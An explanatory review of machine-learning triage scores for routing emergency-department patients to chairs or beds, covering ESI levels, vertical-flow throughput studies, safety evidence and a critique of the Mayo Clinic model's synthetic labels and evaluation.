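# Machine-learning risk scores for routing emergency-department patients: effects on throughput and safety

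## How emergency departments sort patients, and where a risk score fits

An emergency department (ED) is the hospital unit that takes unscheduled patients at any hour. Staff cannot control how many people arrive or when, so they have to decide who goes first, to which room and to which staff. A nurse does most of this sorting, called triage, in a few minutes near the door. Over the past decade, some hospitals have added a machine-learning risk score to triage. The score estimates a patient's probability of a specified outcome, such as needing a bed or being admitted. It can be used to identify patients who can have vertical care, which means assessment and treatment in a chair, without an ED bed. Hospitals in Arizona, Sydney, Maastricht and Istanbul, among others, have tried scores for this or closely related purposes.

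Rising patient volume is driving these experiments. US emergency visits rose from 137 million in 2015 to 155 million in 2022, according to *Condition-Specific Protocols Used in the Emergency Department Observation Unit* (2026). The median visit lasts a little over two and a half hours, according to federal data that Goldman and Reed (2026) reported in the Axios newsletter *Groups urge safe harbor for trial sponsors*.

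### From the door to a disposition

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage scale that most US departments use, describes a 45-year-old patient with pain and swelling in the lower left leg that started after a twelve-hour car trip. A triage nurse asks about the leg, takes vital signs and assigns a level of urgency. The patient sits in the waiting room until a bed is free. A physician then examines the leg and orders blood tests and a scan of the veins. After the results come back, the last step is disposition, the decision to discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Length of stay (LOS) runs from arrival until the patient physically leaves the department.

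For much of that time nobody is examining or treating the leg. The patient is in a bed because the department gives each patient one when their turn comes, and nobody else can use it until the results are back. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, 2023), a study with the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, identifies the lack of free beds as a main bottleneck.

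Boarding, when an admitted patient waits in the ED for an inpatient bed, makes the shortage worse. Boarders still need nursing, and they tend to occupy the more private rooms, which pushes new arrivals into hallways and curtained spaces, as *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* (2025) describes. The share of patients admitted through US emergency departments who waited at least four hours for a bed rose from one in eight in September 2017 to one in four in September 2024, Loftus (2026) reported in *Hospitals Are So Crowded Patients Spend 24 Hours in the E.R. Hallways*. The share peaked at over 40% in January 2022, according to *The potential for patient-reported data and narratives to improve quality* (2025). Loftus also cites the consulting firm Vizient's median wait for April to June 2026, which was five hours, or close to the bed time used by two ordinary visits.

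New arrivals wait longer as a result. Across 397 hospitals, *Nurse Staffing and Emergency Department Crowding* (2026) found that stays were about ten minutes longer for each standard deviation increase in nurse-reported boarding. This is a correlation, and crowded hospitals differ in other ways too. The causes of the problem are mostly outside the ED. *Systemic solutions to emergency department boarding* (2025) cites evidence linking waits beyond four hours to hospital occupancy above 85%, and changing the seating in the ED does not add inpatient beds. But a department can change by itself how many of its remaining beds go to people who could do without one.

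### The five levels, and the trouble with level 3

The nurse's level comes from the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs? If yes, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If yes, level 2.
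3. How many different types of resource will the patient need before disposition? None means level 5, one means level 4, two or more mean level 3.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level, and perhaps raise it to 2.

The third question asks for the number of different types of resource, so a blood count plus an electrolyte panel is one resource (laboratory tests), while a blood count plus a chest X-ray is two. Tablets, crutches and the physical examination do not count as resources. A patient who has lost an inhaler and feels fine is a level 5, and a healthy 19-year-old whose sore throat needs a culture is a level 4. The patient with the swollen leg is a level 3 because they need laboratory tests and a vascular scan.

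*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Nurses assigned 61.4% of these visits to level 3, and fewer than 1% each to levels 1 and 5.

Level 3 holds three in five patients, so it does little to sort them. It is also a poor guide to routing because the resource count doesn't reflect whether a patient has to lie down. The handbook's other level-3 example is a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, who will need blood tests, intravenous fluid, a CT scan and perhaps a surgeon. That patient very probably needs a bed, while the one with the swollen leg might manage in a chair between the blood draw and the scan. Seating all level-3 patients would not be safe either. According to *NHAMCS validation of emergency severity index*, US hospitals admitted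 15.5% of level-3 patients in 2011, compared with 3% to 4% at levels 4 and 5. Those figures are old, but if the rate is still similar, about one in six of the level-3 patients seated would later be admitted.

Nurses also assign some patients the wrong level. Undertriage means assigning a lower urgency than the patient's condition warrants, and overtriage means assigning a higher one. Sax and colleagues defined both so that a computer could identify them from the records afterwards. A level-3 patient counted as undertriaged if a critical intervention followed, and a level-2 or level-3 patient counted as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. By these rules, 3.3% of visits were undertriaged and 28.9% were overtriaged. The rules are strict because they judge the nurse's decision using information that nobody had at triage. Still, the overtriage rate suggests that many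 patients waiting for beds needed few resources.

The first figure is small, but it includes some very ill people. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) later found that nurses had assigned level 3 to 39% of patients with bleeding around the brain and 30% of those with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. Physicians ordered the CT scan for the aortic patients after 46 minutes if the nurse had undertriaged them and after 37 minutes if not. Undertriaged patients with heart attacks had no such delay. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram, which seems to protect these patients from delay whatever their triage level.

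### Three ways around the queue for beds

Emergency departments have three established designs for keeping simpler cases from waiting behind complicated ones. The table below is based on a later manuscript of *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, and the design in its last row is described as the Mayo Clinic implements it.

| Design | Who triages | Who selects patients, and how | Who staffs the area | Separate queue? |
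|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast track | Nurse | The triage level decides: ESI 4 or 5 | Its own staff, often nurse practitioners or physician assistants | Yes |
| Physician in triage | Physician or other licensed provider, with a nurse | Nobody: every patient is seen | The triage provider | No |
| Vertical processing pathway | Nurse | A physician picks from the waiting room | The physician who also treats patients in beds | No |

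Fast track is the simplest to run, but it doesn't help the patient with the swollen leg, because level 3 patients stay in the main queue. At the Kaiser hospitals, only about a fifth of patients would have qualified for it. A physician in triage sees every patient, can order tests immediately and can send some people straight home. However, the department has to staff triage with a physician or similar provider, and published results are mixed.

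The vertical processing pathway (VPP), the rooms and rules for giving selected patients vertical care, sits between the two. A physician reviews the triage notes of waiting patients, calls one into a small room for 15 or 20 minutes, orders tests and sends the patient back to the waiting room until the results arrive. The same patient may go in and out several times. A patient who turns out to need a bed waits for one. The pathway therefore depends on an early guess about who will never need a bed. Several hospitals ran such pathways on staff judgement alone before anyone used a model for that guess.

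### What a score adds, in six patients

Suppose a model estimates each patient's probability of needing a bed. The routing threshold is the score that divides patients between two pathways. In this example, patients who score below it get a chair. The patients and numbers are invented.

| Patient | Score | Needed a bed? | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | No | Chair | Chair |
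| B | 0.2 | No | Chair | Chair |
| C | 0.3 | Yes | Bed | Chair (wrong) |
| D | 0.5 | No | Bed (wrong) | Chair |
| E | 0.7 | Yes | Bed | Bed |
| F | 0.9 | Yes | Bed | Bed |

Misrouting means sending a patient who needs a bed to the vertical pathway, or a patient who doesn't need one to the main ED. Each threshold misroutes one patient in six, but the consequences are very different. At 0.25, D occupies a bed without needing it. At 0.60, the department uses two fewer beds than at 0.25, but C sits in a chair despite needing a bed.

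The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the three patients here who needed a bed with each of the three who did not gives nine pairs. The model orders eight of them correctly (the exception is that C scores below D), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUC does not depend on the thresholds, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

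Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The six scores add up to 2.7 expected beds, close to the three actually needed. If every score were halved, the order of the patients and the AUC of 0.89 would not change, but the expected number of beds would drop to 1.35, and all six patients, including F, would score below the 0.60 threshold and go to chairs. A hospital risks similar routing errors if it copies a threshold from elsewhere without checking calibration.

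ESI has a similar weakness in older patients. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 stays at one US academic centre. The outcome was intensive care within 24 hours or death at any point in the hospital stay. The AUC of the triage level was 0.818 at ages 18 to 64 and 0.754 at 80 and over, so the levels nurses assigned ranked the oldest patients' risk less accurately. The calibration problem was larger. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the observed risk of younger adults at the same levels. A rule that seats patients by level alone would therefore accept a higher risk for older patients than for younger ones at the same level.

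### Three jobs for a score

Hospitals put triage scores to three uses, and results from one do not transfer automatically to another.

Staff can use a risk score to choose a patient's treatment area. The score then predicts whether the patient will need an ED bed, as in the Mayo Clinic pathway, and its typical error is sending the patient to the wrong area. Using the score this way need not change the patient's urgency rating, which matters because the Emergency Nurses Association calls it dangerous to let crowding influence the ESI level. Staff can reasonably consider crowding when they choose the area, even though it has no bearing on how ill the patient is.

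A score can instead recommend an urgency level, which the nurse accepts or overrides. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* describes a tool in use at Johns Hopkins hospitals since 2017. Most hospitals with the tool let staff change its recommendation by at most one level in either direction. At Johns Hopkins, it reduced the share of patients at level 3 and moved more into the lower levels. The main risk is undertriage, which can delay care even for a patient who ends up in the right kind of room.

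The remaining use is to predict admission, so that staff can look for an inpatient bed before the work-up is finished. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* (2025) argues for such forecasts as a remedy for boarding, which the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, says should not exceed four hours. A wrong prediction mostly wastes effort or holds a bed for someone who goes home. Models can predict admission quite well from triage data. The Mayo manuscript cites one by Hong and colleagues (2018), built on three hospital systems, with an AUC of 0.87. But admission is a poor stand-in for needing an ED bed, because a patient like the 22-year-old with abdominal pain may occupy one for hours, get a normal scan and go home.

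### The price of an empty bed

Treating more patients in chairs instead of beds saves time, but it also increases the number who are wrongly judged not to need a bed. Feizi and colleagues note that this "vertical" pathway can slow a department down if too many of its patients have to go back and wait for a bed, or if too many patients who could have used it are occupying beds. A model that ranks patients better reduces the tradeoff between time and safety, because fewer patients who need a bed score below patients who don't. But as long as the ranking is imperfect, raising the threshold far enough will send some patients who need a bed to a chair.

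At New York's Mount Sinai Hospital, a clerk and an experienced nurse sort walk-in patients without a model. After a brief conversation, and without taking vital signs, they assign each patient to a low-, medium- or high-acuity area. Zhang, Shy and Genes (2022), in *Early Rooming Triage*, followed 238,457 such visits. Staff had sent 89% of the patients who went on to have a severe outcome to the medium- or high-acuity area, and 61% of the other patients to the low-acuity area. Although staff erred on the side of caution, 4.4% of the low-acuity group (5,322 of 121,048 visits) still had a severe outcome. The definition of "severe" was broad and included any hospital admission, and staff could move patients who turned out to be sicker than expected.

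Zhang and colleagues suggest shifting the cut-off with demand, so that fewer patients go to the high-acuity area when it is busy. This makes operational sense, but more cases would be missed at the hours when staff have the least time to notice them.

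## Seated care without a risk score

Most departments that have published results on letting nurses and physicians choose which patients sit in chairs report shorter stays. A risk score used for routing therefore has to improve on the choices of experienced staff, which is harder than improving on a department that gives everyone a bed. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies without a concurrent control group, so the measured effect includes anything else that changed over the same period, such as the season or the supply of inpatient beds.

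### How much time it saves

The largest study is by Garrett and colleagues, *The effect of vertical split-flow patient management on emergency department throughput* (2018). It covers about 222,000 visits to a 74-bed teaching department in the year before and the year after staff stopped putting level 4 and 5 patients straight into beds. Staff instead gave these patients "virtual beds", meaning they saw a clinician, had tests and received any urgent treatment in smaller waiting and treatment areas before getting a physical bed.

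LOS fell by 17 minutes across the whole department (95% confidence interval 15 to 18). The Center for Health Design, a nonprofit that summarised the study, reports a saving of 90 patient-hours a day. The wait to see a clinician rose slightly, from 34 to 36 minutes, so the saving came later in the visit. Satisfaction scores did not change significantly. The confidence interval is narrow because the number of visits was large, and it does not account for other differences between the two years.

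Hsieh and colleagues studied only level 3 patients in *Implementation of Vertical Split Flow Model for Patient Throughput* (2023). At a community hospital, these patients stayed an average of 283 minutes in the three months before vertical split flow and 251 minutes in the three months after. If the later patients were less ill, that could explain part of the 32-minute difference.

The biggest drop was at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, the setting of *A physician-nurse team adjacent to triage shortens length of stay* (2024). The hospital put an attending physician and a licensed practical nurse next to triage. The nurse could draw blood and place intravenous lines but had a narrower licence than a registered nurse. The team or the triage nurse picked waiting patients who would probably go home after their tests and who needed neither a stretcher nor continuous heart monitoring.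 After an examination in a private room, each patient sat in a hallway chair in view of the team, which typically had eight to ten patients at once.

Mean LOS fell by 67 minutes, or by 46 after adjustment for age, triage level, crowding, boarding and other factors. The share of patients who left without being seen fell from 6.7% to 3.3%. But the team handled only 18% of the later visits, with a mean stay of 237 minutes, so the other patients must have averaged about 468 minutes. That is about 24 minutes less than the average for all patients in the earlier period, even though the team had taken many of the quicker cases. Freed beds may have shortened these other patients' stays, and so may the hospital's separate efforts to move inpatients along, noted in the paper. Admitted patients' stays fell by 100 minutes, although the team admitted only 4% of the patients it saw.

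*Lean-Based Approach to Improve Emergency Department Throughput* (Kenny, Rosania and Lu, 2024) describes a trial of chairs for patients awaiting results in an existing fast track at University Hospital in Newark. Patients had previously kept an examination room until disposition. In the trial, clinicians used six of the twelve rooms for new arrivals and sent patients to a results-waiting area after examining them. Length of stay fell by 31 minutes, but the trial had only 179 patients and the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

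| Study | Visits | Mean LOS, minutes | Staffing | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | About 222,000 | 17 less, adjusted | No increase | None among the listed outcomes |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 10,638, all level 3 | 283 to 251 | No increase needed | None in the abstract |
| *A physician-nurse team adjacent to triage shortens length of stay* | 23,516, all under 65 | 492 to 425 | Physician moved from a closed unit | 72-hour returns, 5.1% to 4.0% |
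| Kenny and colleagues | 20,093 before, 179 in the trial | 359 to 328 | Unchanged | None |

Reviews are favourable too. *Throughput interventions to reduce emergency department crowding*, by Grant, Bayley and colleagues, found that reported reductions in LOS were larger for changes to triage and patient streaming than for other kinds of intervention. *Dedicated Vertical Physician Pilot in a Rotational Patient Assignment Emergency Department*, by Hodgson, Monas and colleagues (2026), cites several reviews as evidence of favourable effects on throughput, including *Overcoming stagnant flow*, a scoping review of vertical movement by Lowie and colleagues (2024). A scoping review maps a literature and usually doesn't pool its results, so this one is weak evidence for any particular number of minutes saved. The published record may also overstate the benefits of vertical flow. A newsletter from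 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2025) describes its success as variable and criticises how rarely departments share their experience.

### Why a chair can shorten the queue

Part of the gain comes from freeing beds by seating some patients in chairs. The average number of occupied beds equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each patient spends in one (Little's law, from queueing theory). If six patients an hour each occupy a bed for four hours, an average of 24 beds are full. If two of the six sit in chairs instead, the average drops to 16.

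Tests can also start earlier. A patient who waits 60 minutes for a bed and then 90 minutes for blood results gets them 150 minutes after arrival. If a physician orders the tests at 20 minutes, the results are ready at 110 minutes, and the patient may never need a bed.

Finally, a separate stream lets short cases go ahead of long ones, which lowers mean LOS even if nobody works faster. Suppose one physician has a 60-minute case and a 10-minute case. If the long case goes first, the patients finish after 60 and 70 minutes, an average of 65. If the short case goes first, they finish after 10 and 70 minutes, an average of 40. But the patient with the long case, who is probably the sicker of the two, waits an extra ten minutes, and a falling mean LOS can hide that delay. In *Does Practice Match Protocol?*, Tsige, Nasir and colleagues (2024) raise the concern that patients in separate low-acuity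 areas may see a clinician before sicker people who arrived at about the same time.

There is little direct evidence that freeing beds produces the gain. *A Multimodal Evaluation of an Emergency Department Electronic Tracking Board Utility* describes a department where staff could mark a patient "OK for chairs" on an electronic board. Staff moved 56,852 patients to chairs over the study period and used the mark for about 4% of them. Marked patients spent a median of 148 minutes on a stretcher, against 154 for the rest, but total LOS was almost identical (264 and 265 minutes). Any benefit from freeing a stretcher six minutes sooner would go to the next patient in line, and this comparison does not measure that.

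### Extra physicians or better selection?

Stony Brook added a physician to see new patients without hiring anyone, by reassigning attendings from a clinical decision unit that had closed for lack of nurses. Their new shift ran for 16 hours each weekday, in a department whose adult areas have 129 attending hours a day. Some of the 46 minutes probably comes from those hours and would have appeared whichever patients the team picked.

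Youssef, Benabbas and Choe (2024), in *Interventions to improve emergency department throughput and care delivery indicators*, reviewed 20 randomised trials of changes to emergency care. Adding a physician to triage brought the disposition decision forward by 28 minutes (95% confidence interval 19 to 37) and cut the risk of a patient leaving unseen by 24%. Patients leave after this decision, so the 28 minutes isn't strictly comparable with a change in length of stay. It is still a large effect for a design that doesn't depend on choosing the right patients for chairs.

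Hodgson, Monas and colleagues tested the effect of taking the dedicated physician from the existing rota. Mayo Clinic Arizona already had a vertical pathway, and on five Mondays in early 2026 it assigned one physician to that pathway alone. Compared with three earlier Mondays, the median stay of discharged patients fell from 226 to 219 minutes across the department but rose from 142.5 to 161 minutes among those who started in the vertical area. The other physicians called their workload manageable in only 9 of 29 survey responses, compared with 15 of 18 on ordinary days, and several complained that they had lost the simpler cases. Eight mornings are too few to settle much, and because the seating was in place throughout, the pilot tested only the dedicated physician. Still, it suggests that a department can't count on a gain from rearranging the physicians it already has.

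The Newark emergency department saw 20.5 patients per eight-hour shift instead of 17, with no change in staffing. However, clinicians who had helped plan the change staffed the first trial, and volunteers staffed the second. After the trials ended, staff did not use the new process consistently unless specifically instructed to.

The estimates of 17 minutes from Garrett and colleagues and 32 minutes from Hsieh and colleagues are therefore the least confounded by staffing. Both compare seated care with a department that previously lacked it. Where physicians already choose patients for seated care, a score can help only by improving those choices, so the gain may be smaller. Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) reported a gain of about 11 minutes in that situation in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*.

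### How well staff choose

A score is more directly comparable with the accuracy of staff selection. In Newark, just over half of fast-track patients were level 3. Staff admitted 2.9% of these patients, compared with 17.4% of the level 3 patients whom triage had sent to the acute area. Staff using ordinary triage information had separated level 3 patients into two very different groups. Admission is only a stand-in for needing an ED bed, but guessing would be unlikely to produce a sixfold difference.

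The Mayo pilot has a more direct measure of misrouting, because the hospital recorded every seated patient who later had to move to a bed. This happened to 15 of 68 patients (22.1%) on the comparison Mondays and 5 of 130 (3.8%) with the dedicated physician. The hospital's standing rules were based partly on its own modelling work, so the first figure doesn't reflect human judgement alone. The improvement may not reflect better judgement either, because a patient who needed a bed during the pilot also needed a new physician, and Hodgson, Monas and colleagues suspect that this discouraged borderline choices. The median age of discharged patients in the vertical area fell from 73 to 64.5.

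A cautious physician can keep the rate of moves from chair to bed low by seating only the easiest patients. To distinguish caution from skill, a department would also have to count the patients who were given beds but could have sat. Neither hospital reports that number.

Departments also differ in how ill a patient they will seat. The vertical zone in *Impact of Scribes with Flow Coordination Duties on Throughput* admitted 24% of its patients in 2014, while the fast track in the same department admitted 0.8%. A quarter of the vertical zone's patients were 65 or older. Stony Brook's team admitted 4% of its patients and did not treat anyone in that age group. An error rate from one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another.

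### What can go wrong in a chair

The most serious hazard is that a patient gets worse and nobody notices. Duke University Hospital had this problem in its hallways, which had become regular treatment areas as patient volume grew. *How We Implemented A Split Flow Hallway* (McCartt, Ramos and Siewny, 2026) describes safety reports of critically ill patients being sent to the hallway or deteriorating there. The hospital responded with fixed staffing, written selection criteria, remote monitoring and better privacy. Over the next 53 weeks, staff treated 11,602 hallway patients and filed no hallway-related safety reports.

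The absence of reported events is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if staff had reported every event, zero in 11,602 would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 3,900. Reports also depend on staff recognising an event and taking the time to write it up, which they are least likely to do when the hallway is full.

Patients in chairs are harder to monitor than patients in beds. A patient in a bed can stay connected to a monitor, but one who moves between an examination room and a waiting area depends on staff to repeat the vital signs. There is little evidence on how often staff should do this. Royal United Hospitals Bath's *Emergency Department Patient Flow* (2024), a literature bulletin, summarises an exercise in which twelve Australian experts agreed on whether to check vital signs in 15 of 19 circumstances. The experts concluded that the practice still needs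 empirical evidence. Responsibility for seated patients can also lapse at handover. At Stony Brook, any patients left in the chairs at the end of the evening shift moved to the main department and a new team, and staff can lose information at each such handover.

Seated care also reduces privacy. *A Qualitative Study of the Theory Behind the Chairs* describes treatment zones with three curtained stretchers and six uncurtained chairs side by side. Staff said the chairs were there "to keep upright patients upright". A patient in one of them may have to discuss symptoms within earshot of five strangers, and could leave out something that matters to the diagnosis. A private examination room, as at Stony Brook, removes much of this problem, though patients may still receive results and follow-up questions in the hallway. None of the throughput studies measured what information patients withheld.

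However, patients who are not given a chair often wait unexamined in the waiting room rather than in a monitored bed. *The Impact of an Emergency Department Front-End Redesign on Patient-Reported Satisfaction* describes a vertical area where a physician, a nurse and a technician aimed to see each patient briefly and catch time-sensitive conditions. The fall in patients leaving unseen at Stony Brook supports seated care for the same reason. Seated care could therefore improve or worsen safety overall, and only outcome data can show which.

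Data on return visits and readmissions are scarce. *Safety and Effectiveness of Fast-Track Systems in Pediatric Urgent Care Units* (Alahmadi, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of fast-track systems for children. Nine reported shorter stays, but only three reported return visits or readmissions. Two of those three found no significant change, and the other made no statistical comparison.

Stony Brook tracked 72-hour returns, meaning new ED visits within 72 hours of departure, which are a rough sign of missed illness or early discharge. The rate fell from 5.1% to 4.0%, but this is weak evidence that the team's care was safe, because the hospital calculated the rate for the whole department and the later period had about twice the share of level 4 and 5 patients. The team cared for 18% of patients, so even a rise in those patients' return rate from 4% to 5% would have added less than 0.2 percentage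 points to the department's figure.

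## How the Mayo Clinic score predicts who needs a bed

The Mayo Clinic model uses what a nurse records at triage to estimate the probability that a patient will need an ED bed. It ranks patients fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.85. However, the hospital had put almost every patient in a bed, so the researchers had few real examples of patients who managed without one. They used rules to supply the missing examples, so the AUC is informative only to the extent that those rules are sound.

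### How physicians chose before the model

Mayo Clinic Arizona's old ED had 26 treatment rooms, up to nine hallway spaces and a vertical pathway, which was a single one-patient room next to the waiting area. For this pathway, physicians chose waiting patients who seemed unlikely to need intravenous medication or anything else that requires a bed. They chose 6.3% of patients, and 72% of those later took a bed anyway, according to *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*.

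The researchers give the 72% too much weight as a sign that physicians chose inaccurately. Some physicians used the room only to start tests early, with no plan to finish the visit there. Staff also moved patients to a bed after their visit to the room if one came free, so taking a bed doesn't prove that the patient needed it. In December 2022 the hospital moved to a new building with about twice as many beds. In early 2024 physicians there were still choosing patients ad hoc, from a similar mix of ages and triage levels, but only 30% of the patients they picked went on to a bed. The 72% must therefore reflect more than how physicians selected patients.

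The physicians' choices followed a pattern that a model or a physician could learn. In *Physician-Driven Early Evaluation*, Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that 21.4% of the patients assessed in the vertical space had an arm or leg problem and 13.5% had a skin complaint. In the model's data, those complaints account for 10.9% and 4.8% of all visits. Seated patients with abdominal or chest pain were more likely than others to end up in a bed, and those with skin complaints were less likely.

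### What the model knows about a patient

The researchers used the records of all 49,350 patients treated in the old ED between 7 October 2018 and 31 December 2019. The period starts with a new electronic record system and ends before the pandemic. *Management Science* published the study in July 2026 (HealthDay, *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED*, 2026). The old ED building had by then been closed for more than three years.

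The model can use only what staff know at the end of triage:

- the ESI level
- age, gender and race
- blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation
- the main complaint, sorted into 28 categories such as chest pain, skin or eye complaints

Few values are missing (2.4% for temperature and under 1% for everything else). The list leaves out medical history and the nurse's free text, so "chest pain" looks the same whether the nurse wrote "since this morning, sweating" or "only when coughing".

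It is unclear how much the final model relied on race. The manuscript lists race among the potential predictors, but Hodgson and colleagues' 2025 clinical paper on the same model mentions only triage level, complaint, age and vital signs. This matters because the model learns from the care patients received. If physicians had ordered fewer scans for Black patients with the same complaint, the model could learn to predict that Black patients need fewer beds. The data include 2,037 Black patients, about 4% of the total, which is a small group for detecting such a problem.

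### Three ways to count as "no bed needed"

Training a model like this requires past patients with known answers, called labels. Only 901 patients had gone through the vertical pathway and left without ever taking a bed. The researchers call these golden labels. Nearly everyone else had occupied a bed, and nobody knows which of them could have sat in a chair instead. The researchers worked with the hospital's emergency physicians to write two rules for identifying patients who probably could have, and called the results synthetic labels.

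| Label | Patients | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| No bed needed (golden) | 901 | Seen in the vertical pathway and discharged without a bed |
| No bed needed (rule for level 3) | 4,034 | Had a bed and went home within two hours of first contact, with no intravenous medication or fluid and no X-ray, CT or ultrasound |
| No bed needed (rule for levels 4 and 5) | 4,861 | Had a bed and went home, with no intravenous medication or fluid |
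| Bed needed | 39,554 | Everyone else |

9,796 patients (19.85%) are labeled as not needing a bed, ten times the proportion who actually went without one. The rules produced 91% of those labels.

The level 3 rule is so strict that a single scan would make the patient with the swollen leg from the *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* count as needing a bed. Hodgson and colleagues instead describe the time limit as a total length of stay under two hours, which would be even stricter because it includes the wait to see a physician.

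The rule for levels 4 and 5 is looser, with no time limit and no restriction on scans. If a nurse assigned level 4 to a frail 85-year-old who had a minor fall, got an X-ray and went home after five hours, the patient would count as not needing a bed, even though they may well have needed to lie down.

Because the rules differ, the nurse's triage level alone can determine the label. Suppose two patients with sprained ankles each have an X-ray and go home after 90 minutes. The first patient's nurse expects only the X-ray and assigns level 4. The second patient's nurse also expects a blood test and assigns level 3, but the physician decides not to order the test. The first patient counts as not needing a bed and the second as needing one, although they received identical care.

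### Six algorithms with similar results

The researchers trained six kinds of model on these labels and measured each one's AUC on patients held back from training. They repeated this with five random splits of the data and averaged the results.

| Algorithm | How it works | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.846 |
| Multilayer perceptron | A small neural network | 0.845 |
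| XGBoost | Builds trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors | 0.845 |
| CART | A single decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions | 0.844 |
| Support vector machine | Finds a boundary between the two groups | 0.832 |
| Regularised logistic regression | Adds up weighted inputs | 0.822 |

Hodgson and colleagues used a random forest as their final model, but the choice of algorithm made little difference. A single decision tree scored within 0.002 of the random forest, which averages many trees. This helps hospitals that want a rule their staff can read, and the Mayo team later turned its results into a short decision tree. But the gap may be small because the training labels came mostly from a few yes-or-no rules about triage level and treatment, which a decision tree is well suited to recovering.

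The researchers used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. The predicted need for a bed rose with age and triage urgency. It was also higher for patients with low blood pressure, low oxygen saturation, or complaints such as abdominal pain, chest pain, shortness of breath, weakness and fever. It was lower for patients with skin, eye or urinary complaints and for those sent in with an abnormal test result.

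This makes clinical sense, but it partly follows from how the researchers defined the labels. Abdominal pain often leads to a CT scan or intravenous fluid, and a level 3 patient who gets either one can't be labeled "no bed needed". The model may therefore be predicting scans and intravenous fluid as much as the need to lie down.

Hodgson and colleagues give different reasons why eye, skin and urinary complaints lowered the score. Patients with eye problems often need no scan but can occupy a bed for a long time while they wait for a specialist. The hospital classed partial loss of the visual field, a possible sign of stroke, as a neurological complaint. Skin problems may need blood tests or a video consultation with a dermatologist, but they rarely need advanced imaging. Urinary complaints suited the pathway because the hospital had a private area for placing catheters and doing pelvic examinations.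 Hodgson and colleagues warn that an ED with only chairs may not be able to seat those patients, so at least one of the model's strongest predictors depends on which rooms an ED has.

### How hard the test was

The researchers saw the danger of testing a model on labels made by rule. The triage level is an input to the model and also helps define the labels, so a model could score well just by learning the rule. They therefore put all 8,895 rule-based "no bed needed" patients in the training data and all 901 golden ones in the test data. They split the patients labelled as needing a bed at random, in the same proportion, which puts about 3,640 of them in each test set. (Hodgson and colleagues describe the test set as containing only golden cases, but that can't be literally true, because an AUC requires patients from both groups.)

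This was a sensible choice. The model learned "no bed needed" from patients who had all occupied beds, yet it could still identify patients who had gone without one, so the rules must capture real differences in who needs a bed.

Moving the rule-based patients into the training data doesn't fully remove the circularity, because it also removed them from the test. The only level 4 and 5 patients left in the test's "bed needed" group are those who had intravenous treatment or did not go home. Simply giving every level 4 and 5 patient a chair would therefore make few errors in this test, even if many of the 4,861 patients covered by the rule had really needed their beds.

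It is hard to tell how much the model adds to the triage level that nurses already assign, because the researchers compare the six algorithms with each other but give no AUC for the ESI level alone. The model would be a modest refinement of existing triage if that AUC were 0.80, but a major improvement if it were 0.65.

Physicians had also chosen all 901 golden patients, after reading the same triage information that the model uses. They chose mostly in the middle of the day. Between noon and 1 p.m. they saw about 17% of level 3 and 25% of level 4 patients in the pathway, which was closed overnight. The test therefore partly measures whether the model agrees with physicians about who looks suitable for a chair. It measures much less well whether the model can find suitable patients whom physicians overlooked, and a score would need to find those patients to free more beds.

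Many of the comparisons in the test are also easy, such as a rash against a stroke. Suppose half of the patients who needed a bed were obvious cases, and the model ranked them correctly 98% of the time. It could then be right only 72% of the time for the other half, where a physician might hesitate, and still have an AUC of 0.85. (These percentages are invented.)

A harder test would use only the roughly 3,100 patients whom physicians had picked, of whom about 2,200 went on to get a bed and 901 did not. If the model had given clearly higher scores to the patients who got a bed, it would have detected something that physicians missed. The researchers do not report this comparison, so the AUC is not evidence that the model selects patients better than physicians do.

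The standard deviation of the random forest's AUC across the five splits, only 0.0025, also understates the uncertainty in the result. Every test set contained the same 901 golden patients, and only the patients who needed a bed changed, so the standard deviation doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether those 901 are typical.

### Whether the probabilities are right

A good AUC doesn't guarantee good calibration, and the manuscript's account of the model includes no calibration results. *Electronic Companion to Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, the published appendix by Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, describes the model's development and lists the same six AUCs, also without calibration results.

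This matters less for Mayo's routing threshold because the threshold can work on ranks, for example by sending the lowest-scoring 15% of patients to the vertical pathway. It would matter a lot to a hospital that wanted to show staff the score as a percentage.

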